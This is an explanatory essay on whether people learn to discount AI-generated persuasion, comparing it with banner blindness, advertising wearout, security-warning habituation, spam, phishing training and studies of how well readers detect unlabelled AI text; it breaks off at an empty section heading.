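# Do audiences learn to discount AI-generated messages? Habituation and the decay of AI influence

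## What it would mean for AI influence to wear off

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do. It mostly relies on large language models, programs that learn to write and converse from large amounts of text. A sender can use one to write emails, posts and advertisements, or let it argue with someone directly as a chatbot. Experimenters have used chatbots to shift voters' preferences, talk people into and out of conspiracy beliefs, and get them to buy things, sign petitions and give money. Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.

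Most of these experiments measure how a message or conversation affects a person soon afterwards. They don't show how the thousandth would affect that person. People learned to overlook banner advertisements and delete spam, and they might learn to disregard AI persuasion too.

The strongest form of the expectation is that AI persuasion works well now partly because it is new, and people have not yet learned what it looks like or what senders use it for. As they see more of it, they will learn both and give AI-made arguments less weight, even when the message and the sender are new to them. The effect of an average message will keep falling however good the systems become. If this is right, effects measured today overstate the influence that AI will have in ten years.

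In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that their chatbots were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Among the barriers that could slow the impact of persuasive AI, they include the possibility that it "might be self-limiting" if people come to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-made. They judge the evidence for this to be weak, because research has not found that labelling messages as AI-made reduces their impact. That is a fair reading, but a labelling experiment only measures how readers react given what they believe about AI that day. It cannot show how they would react to the same label after five years of bad experiences.

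### Four ways for a message to lose its force

Suppose a language model sends a voter a message every morning in favour of a new tram line, and by December the messages no longer influence the voter. Several different things could explain this.

The voter may have habituated. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, without any deliberate judgement about it, as when people stop noticing a ticking clock. Or the voter may have discounted the messages, which means giving them less weight because of a belief about their source or purpose. For example, the voter may have worked out that a campaign's software writes them and concluded that the arguments deserve little trust. The voter may also have forgotten, if a message in October was persuasive but its effect then faded, as it would have done whether or not more messages arrived. Finally, the email provider's software may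 have filtered the later messages into a junk folder, so that the voter never saw them and nothing in the voter's mind changed.

All four make a sender's statistics decline in the same way, which is why people confuse them, but some protect the voter much more than others. Someone who has forgotten one message may be just as open to the next, so the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured months after their conversations isn't evidence of learned resistance. A filter protects people only from the messages it catches. Habituation weakens the response to messages that resemble the earlier ones. Only discounting could protect the voter against a new argument in a new format, and only if the voter can tell that it is the kind of message they distrust.

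Older research on resistance makes a similar distinction. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, separate avoidance, such as leaving the room or not looking at a banner, from contesting, in which people dispute a message's content, its source or the tactic behind it. Disputing the source takes less effort than counterarguing, because readers need only one cue and don't have to think the argument through. If people ever learn to discount AI messages in bulk, they will probably do it by disputing the source.

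### What habituation would look like

Psychologists have run experiments on habituation since the early twentieth century, and they agree more about how it behaves than about why. Thompson and Spencer published a list of nine characteristics in 1966. Rankin and colleagues revised the list in 2009 and added a tenth, that some habituation lasts for hours, days or weeks. Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, quote the revised wording and note that it is based on responses such as startle in rats and leg flexion in cats. Applying the list to political messages is therefore an analogy, but a useful one, because it yields predictions that differ from those of discounting.

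Habituation is stimulus-specific, meaning that the response falls more for the repeated stimulus than for a different one. Thompson and Spencer, whose list appears in Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation*, stressed that habituation also generalises to other stimuli. The two descriptions are compatible because habituation generalises less as the stimuli grow less alike. A reader who has habituated to cheerful promotional posts should respond to a sober letter from the same language model almost as if it were the first AI message they had read. This is a problem for the hypothesis because what AI messages have in common is how they are produced, and readers can habituate only to features they can perceive, such as layout or tone of voice.

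A habituated response recovers after a pause. If the messages stop between elections, readers should regain at least part of the response they had lost. Over several rounds of repetition and rest, though, the response should decline faster each time.

A different stimulus, usually a strong one, disrupts habituation and brings back the response to the original stimulus. Psychologists call this effect dishabituation, and it weakens with repetition. One startling video in a run of routine messages should therefore make the next routine message work again.

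More frequent stimulation makes a response decline faster and, once it has bottomed out, recover faster. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021) point out in their review, *Context-Specific Habituation*, that habituation can also be specific to the place where it developed, so people who ignore AI-written replies under news videos might attend to them again in a private chat. Weak stimuli lose their effect sooner than strong ones, and very intense stimuli may not lose it at all.

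Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, has an explanation for that last exception. In Gershman's model an organism estimates the strength of a signal, and its response equals the probability that the true strength exceeds some threshold of danger or importance:

response = Φ((estimate − threshold) ÷ uncertainty)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance from the threshold into a probability. Repetition shrinks the uncertainty. If the estimate lies one unit below the threshold, cutting the uncertainty from 1 to 0.5 lowers the response from 16% to about 2%. If the estimate lies one unit above the threshold, the same cut raises the response from 84% to about 98%, which psychologists call sensitisation. In this model, repeated contact lets an organism find out whether a signal matters. If the model applies to AI messages, repetition could weaken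 or strengthen people's responses. For example, people who keep finding a chatbot's answers useful would learn to attend to them more.

The marks of habituation can also be used to test for it. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) describes a thirsty rat that works less and less for water during a session. The rat may have habituated to the water, or it may be less thirsty. Researchers can tell which by changing the stimulus or interrupting with a new one, since neither would revive a response that had fallen for lack of thirst. The same test would work on a reader whose opinions have stopped changing. If the same arguments in a new style start to change them again, the reader had habituated. If not, the reader may have learned to distrust the source, or may already have been persuaded as much as those arguments could persuade anyone.

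### Persuasion knowledge

The standard theory of discounting comes from consumer research. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) complained that theories of persuasion had ignored what audiences know about persuaders' goals and tactics. They use the term "persuasion knowledge" for people's beliefs about how and why others try to influence them. People build up this knowledge over years and use it to resist influence. It works mainly by changing what a message means to them. For example, a customer enjoys a shop assistant's compliment until she overhears the next customer getting the same one and recognizes it as a sales technique.

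Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, observed this change in a study of flossing. Asking people whether they intend to do something desirable tends to make them more likely to do it. The researchers asked marketing students how likely they were to floss in the coming week, then had them report a week later how often they had. Students who weren't asked the question reported flossing 6.4 times on average, and students who were asked reported 10. When a small tag named the American Dental Association as the question's sponsor, students reported 8.3. When the tag named an invented Association of Dental Products Manufacturers, they reported 1.75, far fewer than the students who weren't asked.

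A parallel question about fatty foods cut students' reported consumption from 4.3 times a week to just under 2. Most of that effect disappeared when the question had a self-interested sponsor, but there was no backlash. These figures are self-reported, and the reversal occurred on only one of the two topics, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

The wording of the question stayed the same throughout, so the students were reacting to a belief about who stood to gain. This distinction matters for AI because believing that a machine wrote a message is different from believing that somebody wants something from you. An AI label, a notice that a message or conversation partner is AI-generated, conveys only the first belief. An intent warning tells readers that an AI may be trying to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political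 persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) drew on Friestad and Wright's theory to write an intent warning, which cut attitude change by about half without significantly lowering people's general trust in AI.

But recognising a tactic does not always lead to resistance. The meta-analysis *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021) found that in most studies persuasion knowledge made people cope more actively and judge marketers less favourably, but results varied considerably. In four studies in *Beyond Skepticism*, persuasion knowledge made a message more credible. Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024), in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, explain that the theory allows for this because people who think a business is trying to help them may respond to its tactics with openness. People could be similarly open to a chatbot that seems helpful.

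In their experiments, people reacted more critically to missing information, such as a restaurant's hygiene grade, when it was left out of a conversation than when it was left out of an ordinary web page. This held for conversations with the Google Assistant. People may therefore apply what they know about evasive conversation partners to chatbots more readily than what they know about advertisements.

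The other difficulty is that discounting a message may take effort. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, people corrected for a suspect question only when they had mental capacity to spare. Fransen and colleagues cite later research in which persuasion knowledge worked automatically, so the role of effort is unsettled. It matters for chatbots because, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, long and rapid replies may leave people less opportunity to evaluate claims and argue back.

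### The chain of conditions

For discounting to make AI influence wear off, all of the following must hold:

1. Readers notice a cue that a message comes from an AI, whether a label or something in the text itself.
2. They link that cue to unreliability or to an intent to persuade.
3. The message then changes their attitudes less than it otherwise would.
4. They carry the lesson over to new messages.
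5. The sender fails to remove the cue.

The process stops if any step fails. Readers might notice that AI wrote a message and not care, or they might think badly of it and still find the argument convincing.

To learn from experience that AI is unreliable, people also have to notice its errors, and they may not. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. People could instead learn that AI is unreliable from news stories, friends and schools, but they would then be learning about its general reputation, which would have little connection to the messages they personally received.

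Of the conditions for AI influence to wear off, the older literature gives the most reason to expect that people will apply what they learn from one message to others. Fransen and colleagues describe how a bad experience with one advertisement can lead people to believe that all advertising is untruthful. Such a broad belief saves people effort and is hard for advertisers to get around, but it also makes people distrust accurate messages along with misleading ones.

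Senders complicate habituation because they can adapt. A laboratory tone stays the same after a rat stops responding to it, but a campaign whose response rate falls can switch models, tell the model to drop a telltale phrase, or sign its messages with a human name. The cues readers have learned are then out of date. A legal duty to label AI-generated messages would help readers notice them, at least when senders obey the law.

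### A simple product

Even a complete chain would affect only one part of a campaign's total influence, which a rough product can express:

influence = people reached × share who attend × attitude change per attentive reader × retention

Retention is the share of a message's immediate effect that is still measurable later. Splitting persuasion into stages is an old idea. The trial protocol *An Automated Text Messaging Intervention to Reduce Substance Use Self-Stigma (Project RESTART)* summarises McGuire's model, in which a recipient must attend to a message, understand it, evaluate it, agree with it and store it in memory. The product combines the middle stages into one number and also includes the size of the audience.

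Each of the four processes acts mainly on a different factor. Filtering reduces the number of people reached, habituation reduces the share of them who pay attention, discounting reduces how much each reader's attitude changes, and forgetting reduces how much of that change lasts.

A hypothetical campaign reaches 1 million people, and one in ten of them reads the message. Readers move by an average of 4 points on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement, and a quarter of that shift remains three months later. The remaining effect is 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 4 × 0.25 = 100,000 person-points, equivalent to 100,000 people each moving by one point. A year later, readers have learned to discount such messages and the average shift has fallen to 2 points, but the campaign now reaches 2 million people. If the other factors hold steady, the total is still 100,000 person-points, even though the effect on the average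 reader has halved.

The other factors may not hold steady. The second million readers may care less about the subject than the first, and sending more messages may speed up habituation or trigger a filter. Platforms can also limit reach by requiring proof of identity before an account may contact anyone. But Hackenburg and colleagues observe that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness per exposure. A sender who loses half the effect on each reader may therefore find it easier to double the audience than to win back readers' trust.

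## How people came to ignore banners, repeated advertisements and spam

People who expect audiences to tire of AI persuasion usually point to banner advertisements and spam, which both get responses far less than 1% of the time. But a low response rate could mean either that people ignored the messages or that software blocked them. Repeated advertisements and computer security warnings are less famous examples, but researchers have studied them in controlled experiments, which makes it easier to tell how repetition affected people.

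### Banners

The online magazine HotWired and 14 sponsors put the first banners on the web in 1994. According to the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen, the average click rate fell from 2% in 1995 to 0.5% in October 1998 and 0.2% in May 2000. Infolinks' *Beating Banner Blindness* (2014) gives about 0.1% for 2011 and 2012. Infolinks, an advertising company, was promoting its own remedy and so had a reason to make banners look bad, but its figure continues the earlier trend. By these figures, the rate fell by about 95% from 1995 to 2012.

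Some of that fall could have happened even if nobody had learned to ignore banners. Suppose a woman clicks on two banners a month. If websites show her 100 banners a month, her click rate is 2%. If they show her 2,000, it is 0.1%, even though she is just as willing to click. The number of banners grew enormously over these years, so we can't tell from click rates alone how much of the fall came from that growth and how much from a change in the audience.

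Banners also lost their novelty, both individually and as a format. The advertising firm DoubleClick reported in 1996 that the chance of a click on a particular banner dropped from 2.7% to under 1% by the fourth time somebody saw it. A new banner would presumably start near the higher rate again, so this kind of burnout can't by itself explain a decline that affected all banners for years. The format was also new in 1995, and some people probably clicked just to find out what would happen.

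The evidence for learned inattention comes from experiments. In 1998 Jan Benway and David Lane asked people to find specific information on a website, and put some of it behind a large, colourful banner. *What Is Banner Blindness?* (Rice, 2020) reports that people succeeded 94% of the time when the route led through a menu, but 54% of the time when it led through a bright red banner. In a second experiment, 55 of 71 people could not afterwards recognise banners that would have helped them with their task.

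In the thesis *Banner blindness*, Benway narrowed down why users overlook banners. Users also overlooked small plain-text banners that looked nothing like advertisements, and animating the graphical ones didn't help. They missed banners more often when the banners were higher on the page, away from the other links. But when Benway gave one menu item a brightly coloured background, users chose it more often and more quickly. Bright colour therefore attracted people where they were already looking, but did little for a banner elsewhere.

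Norman (1999), in *Banner Blindness, Human Cognition and Web Design*, proposed that people ignore banners because of where they expect links to be. Someone who wants a link first works out where the links on a page are likely to be, then searches only there. Norman presented this as an untested theory, and suspected that people did see the banners and deliberately scrolled past them.

If Norman is right, Benway's users ignored banners because they had learned that a certain part of the page rarely contains what they want. This is efficient, because they can ignore a message without reading any of it. Banner blindness would then be neither habituation nor discounting in the usual sense. A habituated person should respond again when the stimulus looks different, but these users ignored banners that looked quite different from one another. Discounting usually involves an opinion about whether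 the message is honest, and they didn't need to form one.

Later eye-tracking studies, which record where people look on a screen, support the idea that an advertisement's position affects whether people notice it, but suggest that its appearance also has some effect. *Text Advertising Blindness* found that people missed text advertisements on the right of a page more often than those at the top. A Nielsen Norman Group study described in ClickZ's *Research* found that users avoided flashy graphical advertisements and read text ones more often.

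Whether people notice banners also depends on why they are visiting a site. In one experiment, students who browsed a site freely later recognised more of its banners than students who had searched it for answers. In a Stanford study from 2000, readers of an online magazine looked at 45% of the banners for more than a second. This is evidence against the idea that web users had become blind to banners in general, and it suggests that they ignored banners mainly when they were busy with something else.

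A click is also a poor measure of influence. In 1999 the German publisher Gruner + Jahr, which had advertising space to sell, reported that internet users rated brands more favourably after looking at banners for them. Clicks can also overstate influence. Meredith Vona, an advertising buyer whom Rice interviewed, complained that people constantly click banners on their phones by accident. The 95% fall in the click rate probably overstates how much influence banners lost, though nobody can say by how much.

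### Repeated advertisements

When an advertisement becomes less effective with repetition, advertisers call this "wearout". Research on wearout is about what people think and remember, so it is more relevant to persuasion than click rates are.

The standard explanation is the two-factor account, which the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed in 1970. The first few exposures make something familiar and let people learn about it, so they like it more, until further exposures bore them and they like it less. Both processes operate from the start, but learning slows while boredom builds. Attitudes peak when the boredom from one more exposure would cancel out its benefit.

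In 1979 John Cacioppo and Richard Petty tested for this pattern with arguments. Students listened to a recorded message one, three or five times and then wrote down their thoughts. Agreement was higher after three hearings than after one or five, and counterarguments were fewest after three. Cacioppo and Petty proposed that repetition at first gives listeners more opportunity to take in the arguments, but that tedium or irritation then leads them to argue back.

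The students who heard the message five times were still thinking about it, but less favorably, so they had not habituated to it. Agreement can fall because people think more about a message as well as because they think less about it, so a sender can't infer from falling agreement alone that the audience has stopped listening.

Schmidt and Eisend's meta-analysis, *Advertising Repetition* (2015), found that attitudes towards an advertisement peak at around ten exposures. Recall rises linearly and doesn't level off before the eighth exposure. Repetition therefore helps the advertiser for most of the first ten exposures.

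The figure of ten comes from experiments, in which participants can hardly avoid the advertisement. In ordinary life people miss many of the advertisements shown to them, so it may take many more than ten showings to produce ten real exposures. In later research described by WARC, a marketing information service, Burton, Gollins and colleagues also criticise the convention of planning for three to ten exposures. They attribute the difference between their results and earlier ones partly to the growth in media consumption.

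Wearout happens to a particular advertisement. If viewers like a car commercial less by its tenth showing, that is very weak evidence of how they will respond to the first showing of a different one. Advertisers therefore replace a commercial before it wears out, or make several versions of it. Each new version used to cost money, but a language model can write one for every exposure at almost no cost, so a sender never has to show anyone the same text repeatedly.

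### Security warnings

Computers warn people about unsafe websites, suspicious downloads and apps that request too much access. These warnings are meant to change what people do, though they aren't commercial persuasion. They provide the clearest evidence of habituation outside the laboratory.

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and fell further after that. The researchers then designed "polymorphic" warnings, which change their look each time they appear, and found that the response to these declined much less.

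Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed the process for longer, scanning 15 people on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 40 different warnings four times each, mixed in with ordinary pictures of software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half switched between four variants, such as one with a red background and one that jiggled. People's eyes came to rest on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the loss. It fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

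These are the signs of habituation that animal researchers had described decades earlier. But lying in a scanner and looking at 260 images a day isn't much like using a phone, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone obeyed a warning.

In their second experiment, Vance and colleagues had students download and rank three apps a day from an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Some lists included one of four alarming permissions, such as deleting the user's photos or recording sound at any time. The students had passed a quiz on which permissions to refuse, and knew they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

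At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%. The researchers' statistical model shows how small effects accumulate. For a warning that always looks the same, and leaving aside the recovery after a day's rest, it comes to roughly:

odds of rejecting a risky app = 8 × 0.973ⁿ

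Here n is the number of warnings a student has already seen. The odds start at 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. Each warning lowers them by less than 3%, too little for anyone to notice from one day to the next. After 71 warnings, about what a student saw in three weeks, the odds fall to 1.15 to 1, or 53%. When the warnings' appearance kept changing, each one lowered the odds by only about 1%.

Most of the difference between the groups looks like habituation, though some students may have decided that the warnings were false alarms, since no app ever did them any harm. At the end, the students still rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2 for the safe ones. A new background colour also carried no information about whether an app was dangerous, so a student who had judged the warnings to be worthless would have had no reason to obey the colourful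 ones.

The result also shows that habituation is a limited defence, because people who have habituated to a kind of message can't tell when one of them matters. The students stopped paying attention to these warnings even though they were useful. Vance and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its content changed.

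### Spam

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) provides an unusually good measurement of how rarely spam works. The researchers infiltrated the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked home computers that was sending huge quantities of spam in 2008, and altered some of the messages so that their links led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. Over 26 days they tracked 347.6 million emails advertising an online pharmacy.

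| Stage | Number | Share of emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million emails. By comparison, Kanich and colleagues quote an average response rate of 2.15% for postal advertising. They also cite a 2003 newspaper investigation that credited one spammer with 0.00036 sales per message, or about one in 2,800. If both spam figures are right, sales per message fell by a factor of more than 4,000 in five years. However, the products and mailing lists were different, and the researchers regard the older figure as anecdotal.

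Most of the emails never reached a person, so these figures don't measure how wary people had become. Mail servers never accepted three quarters of them, because the addresses were invalid or the servers blocked known spamming machines. Filters then caught most of the rest. When the researchers had the botnet send the same spam to their own test accounts, Gmail let about one pharmacy email in 15,000 into the inbox, Yahoo about one in 58,000, and Hotmail none.

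We can't calculate how often people responded to the emails they saw, because nobody knows how many they saw. If every provider had filtered as strictly as Gmail, only about 24,000 of the emails would have reached an inbox, and 10,522 visits would mean that nearly half of the recipients clicked. That rate is absurdly high because many smaller providers filtered hardly at all, so far more emails got through. The headline figure is therefore a poor measure of human behaviour. The same uncertainty affects comparisons between countries. Americans responded least and people in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria most, which could be because Americans had better filters, were better informed, or both.

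Another of Storm's campaigns suggests that people were more guarded against some kinds of message than others. Its emails posed as a greeting card from a friend and invited the recipient to download a program to view it. About one in 12 visitors to the fake card site ran the program, while only one in 376 visitors to the pharmacy site tried to buy anything. Downloading a free program is a smaller commitment than spending around $100, so wariness may not explain the whole difference. Still, the card didn't look like an advertisement, and the people who fell for it had probably been deleting pharmacy spam for years.

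The volume of spam seems to have made up for the tiny response rate in this campaign. The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88, but the researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet's activity and that the whole pharmacy operation could take in around $3.5 million a year. They warn against applying their conversion rates to other campaigns.

Spammers also adapted to the filters. When mail servers began to block known senders, spammers switched to hijacked computers. When filters began to recognise the text, they wrote software that made every message slightly different. The filters adapted in turn, which people could hardly have done on their own. Of the hijacked computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a widely used blacklist, and those that weren't on it at the start typically appeared within an hour and a half.

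### Phishing

Phishing emails impersonate someone the recipient trusts to steal a password or install malicious software. They arrive in the same inbox as spam, and employers have spent years and a lot of money teaching staff to recognise them. If training and experience could make people discount a whole class of deceptive messages, we would expect to see it with phishing.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month experiment at a large American healthcare organisation. The security team sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees about once a month. Employees who clicked on the link landed on one of four versions of a training page, some interactive and some adapted to the email they had received. Those in a randomly chosen control group who clicked saw only an error message.

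The click rate among employees in the training groups was, on average, 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group. The control group's average over the ten emails was about 14%, so training prevented roughly one click in eight. The content of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about a change to the vacation policy. The trained groups fell for the vacation email about as often as the control group.

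About 10% of employees clicked on a phishing email in the first month, and by the eighth month 56% had done so at least once. Avoiding one phishing email was a poor predictor of avoiding the next. The employees also had to complete a general security course every year, but those who had taken it recently did no better than those who were overdue.

Part of the problem was that employees spent little time on the training. More than half of the visits to a training page lasted under ten seconds, and employees formally completed the training in fewer than a quarter. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email, but they had chosen to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues also discuss an earlier study by Lain and colleagues in which an email warning of the consequences of future failures worked as well as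 training did. Such exercises may help mostly by reminding people that phishing exists.

An accident during the experiment allows a rough comparison between training and software. The security team had to set the organisation's email system to let the simulated phishing through. In two of the months they got the settings wrong for one group of employees, and the filter quarantined nearly all of the messages. Training, by comparison, prevented one click in eight. Simulated phishing may, however, be easier for a filter to catch than real phishing.

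### When repetition makes a claim more believable

In the examples so far, repetition has mostly ended up working against the sender, but it can also make a statement more believable. This is well established, and psychologists call it the illusory truth effect. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students judge how likely a series of plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. The students grew more confident in the statements that appeared in every session, whether true or false, but not in those they saw only once.

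The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and that people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition increased belief even in claims that contradicted what participants already knew, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber reported in 2021 that belief kept rising over as many as 27 repetitions, although the second exposure increased it the most.

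A warning doesn't necessarily stop repetition from making a claim more believable. In a 2018 study, Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand found that a single earlier exposure made a false news headline seem more accurate, even if it had been labelled as disputed by fact-checkers. Repetition did not make completely absurd claims, such as that the earth is a perfect square, seem more accurate.

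Whether repetition helps or hurts the sender seems to depend mainly on what people do with the message. If they never read it, as with a banner at the edge of the page, repetition can hardly make it familiar. If they read it casually and have no reason to check it, familiarity should make it more credible, especially when it is short and factual and is repeated after days rather than minutes. If they have to follow a long argument several times in a row, they get bored and start to argue against it, as Cacioppo and Petty's students did. People who judge a claim's accuracy when they first see it are also less swayed by its repetition.

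Habituation and the illusory truth effect can occur in the same person, who may be tired of a slogan and still find its claim more plausible than a year ago. Habituation weakens the response to how a message looks or sounds, while the illusory truth effect comes from repetition of its claim. A sender who kept changing the wording and layout while repeating the same claim might therefore hold people's attention and also make the claim more believable. Language models make this kind of variation very easy, though its combined effect is an inference from two separate lines of research.

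### What the successes had in common

The messages people learned to ignore were easy to recognise without reading. The app store experiment tested the effect of this by varying only the appearance of the warnings. After three weeks, the rate at which students obeyed the warnings was 21 percentage points higher when their appearance kept changing than when it stayed the same. Phishing emails have no constant appearance, and the most successful ones in the healthcare experiment looked like routine announcements from the employer.

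The message also tended to appear in a predictable place, so web users could routinely skip the top or right-hand side of a page. Benway's experiments suggest that a predictable place can be enough even without a recognisable appearance, since people overlooked plain text as readily as flashing graphics when it was outside the area they were searching. People can't skip an advertisement this way when it appears within the text they came to read or the answer to a question they asked.

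People usually lost little by ignoring the message. Someone who skips every banner for a year will miss an occasional bargain. But employees can't skip every email about vacation policy, parking fines or shared documents without soon getting into trouble at work, so they have to open each one and judge whether it is phishing. That takes attention they don't always have, and a single lapse can be enough for a phisher to succeed.

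Automatic filters provided much of the protection against spam that people tend to credit to human learning. Unlike a bored or busy reader, a filter applies the same checks to every message. It can also use evidence that readers don't see, such as whether the computer that sent a message has been sending thousands of others. Filters work best against bulk mail from suspicious computers. They have much less evidence to use when a persuasive message comes from an ordinary account or from a chatbot that the user chose to open.

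## Can people recognise AI output that carries no label?

Readers can discount a message for being AI-made only if they know or suspect that it is. Without a label, they have to judge from the message and its surroundings. People could recognise a banner ad by its place on the page without reading it. But an AI-written email arrives in the same inbox and typeface as an email from a colleague, so the reader has little to go on except the writing.

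### Readers without training

Early experiments suggested that people do little better than guess. In 2021 Elizabeth Clark and colleagues asked people to judge whether a person or a machine had written stories, news articles and recipes. Participants were right 58% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and 50% when it was GPT-3, its successor. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman reported accuracy of 50 to 52% in six experiments in which 4,600 people read self-descriptions such as dating and Airbnb profiles.

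People did better in other studies of models from that era. In *A moral Turing test*, participants earned a small bonus for each moral justification they traced to the right source. They identified 64% correctly with one GPT-3-era model and 71% with a more advanced one, so newer models aren't always harder to spot. Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, found 57% accuracy when people read one text at a time, but 78% when they saw a human and an AI social media comment side by side. Comments may be easier to judge, but seeing the two together probably helped too, and readers rarely see such pairs in daily life.

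The most recent synthesis, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found less encouraging results. Only 2 of the studies' 24 results on text were clearly above chance. This count slightly understates how well people did, because Ramos calculated the uncertainty of each result from the number of people judging, regardless of how many texts each person read. Two admissions raters who spotted AI-written personal statements 97% and 99% of the time therefore don't count as clearly better than chance. Average accuracy is more informative, and it was 58% for application statements, essays and academic manuscripts.

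Professional knowledge of the subject doesn't seem to help much. In *Confidence without consensus?*, clinicians correctly identified 62% of human-written urology abstracts, but only 49% of AI-written ones. Their accuracy was lowest for abstracts written by Anthropic's Claude, at 40%.

Experiments on readers also lag behind the models. *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) was published in October 2026 but used answers collected in January 2025, when GPT-4o and o1 were among OpenAI's leading models. The 390 Japanese participants judged seven AI-written comments on a government consultation and one human-written comment. The researchers grouped participants by whether they said they had relied on intuition, style, sentence structure or broader patterns in the text. Those who looked for broader patterns were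 somewhat more accurate than the rest, but still scored near 50%. Here too the result may understate readers' ability, since the researchers counted "can't tell" as a wrong answer.

In most of these experiments, people know that some of the texts may come from an AI. In one study in Ramos's review, 21 women chatted with a partner who was either a person or an AI. Those who knew beforehand that the partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know. With so few participants the exact figures mean little, but a voter reading a friendly message from a stranger, like the second group, doesn't know that it might come from an AI.

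### Learning with and without answers

The clearest demonstration that people can learn to recognise AI text involved telling them after every attempt whether they were right. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words each. Both passages in a pair continued the same source text, one written by the original author and the other by GPT-4o. A randomly chosen group learned the answer after each pair, while the others got their results only at the end.

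People who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who didn't. The feedback group's odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, while the other group didn't improve. The averages include the early pairs, so the gap was probably wider by the end.

People's average confidence was about the same with feedback (4.2 out of 7) as without it (4.3). But with feedback, the most confident answers were usually correct, whereas people who said they were completely certain without it were wrong more than half the time. This could matter as much as the gain in accuracy, because people presumably act on the suspicions they feel sure about.

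It isn't clear how far these results apply to other AI text, because the researchers set GPT-4o to choose the most probable continuation every time, which tends to make a model repetitive. In one passage, a mushroom expert declares his love for mushrooms, then for their smell, shape and colours. The experiment also ended with the session, so it didn't test whether the skill lasts. Earlier attempts at training achieved less. Jakesch and colleagues gave participants feedback and saw no improvement, and Clark and colleagues raised accuracy to only about 55%.

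Some people learn to recognise AI-written text very well without formal training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read magazine and news articles, half of them AI-written, and to explain each verdict in a paragraph. Four of the freelancers rarely or never used language models for writing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles but also 52% of the human ones, little better than chance. A fifth, who edited AI-written text every day, got nearly everything right. The researchers then recruited four more people like the fifth, and all of them did well. On average, these five experts caught 93% of GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. Across 300 articles, with the AI-written ones drawn from several models, their majority vote was wrong once.

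Five people are a small sample, and readers aren't normally paid two dollars to scrutinise an article. Still, luck is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The novices were also nearly as confident as the experts, averaging 4.0 out of 5 against 4.4, so they didn't realise how badly they were doing.

Two studies count against the idea that exposure to AI text is enough to make people better at recognising it. Chein and colleagues found that heavy users of smartphones and social media, who presumably come across more AI text, were no better at telling it from human text and were more likely to mistake it for human. The second finding is only weak evidence that exposure makes people worse, because it came from an exploratory analysis and the researchers measured phone habits rather than how much AI text people had seen. Milička and colleagues found that frequent AI users did no better at the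 study's task than other participants.

These results are consistent with each other if people learn to recognise AI text only when they know which texts AI wrote. An editor who asks a chatbot for a draft knows the chatbot wrote it, and sees hundreds of such drafts a year. Someone scrolling through a feed sees AI and human posts without learning which are which, and someone who uses a chatbot only to look things up may pay no attention to its style. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, most people will learn very little about recognising AI messages from seeing unlabelled ones.

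### Cues and how they go stale

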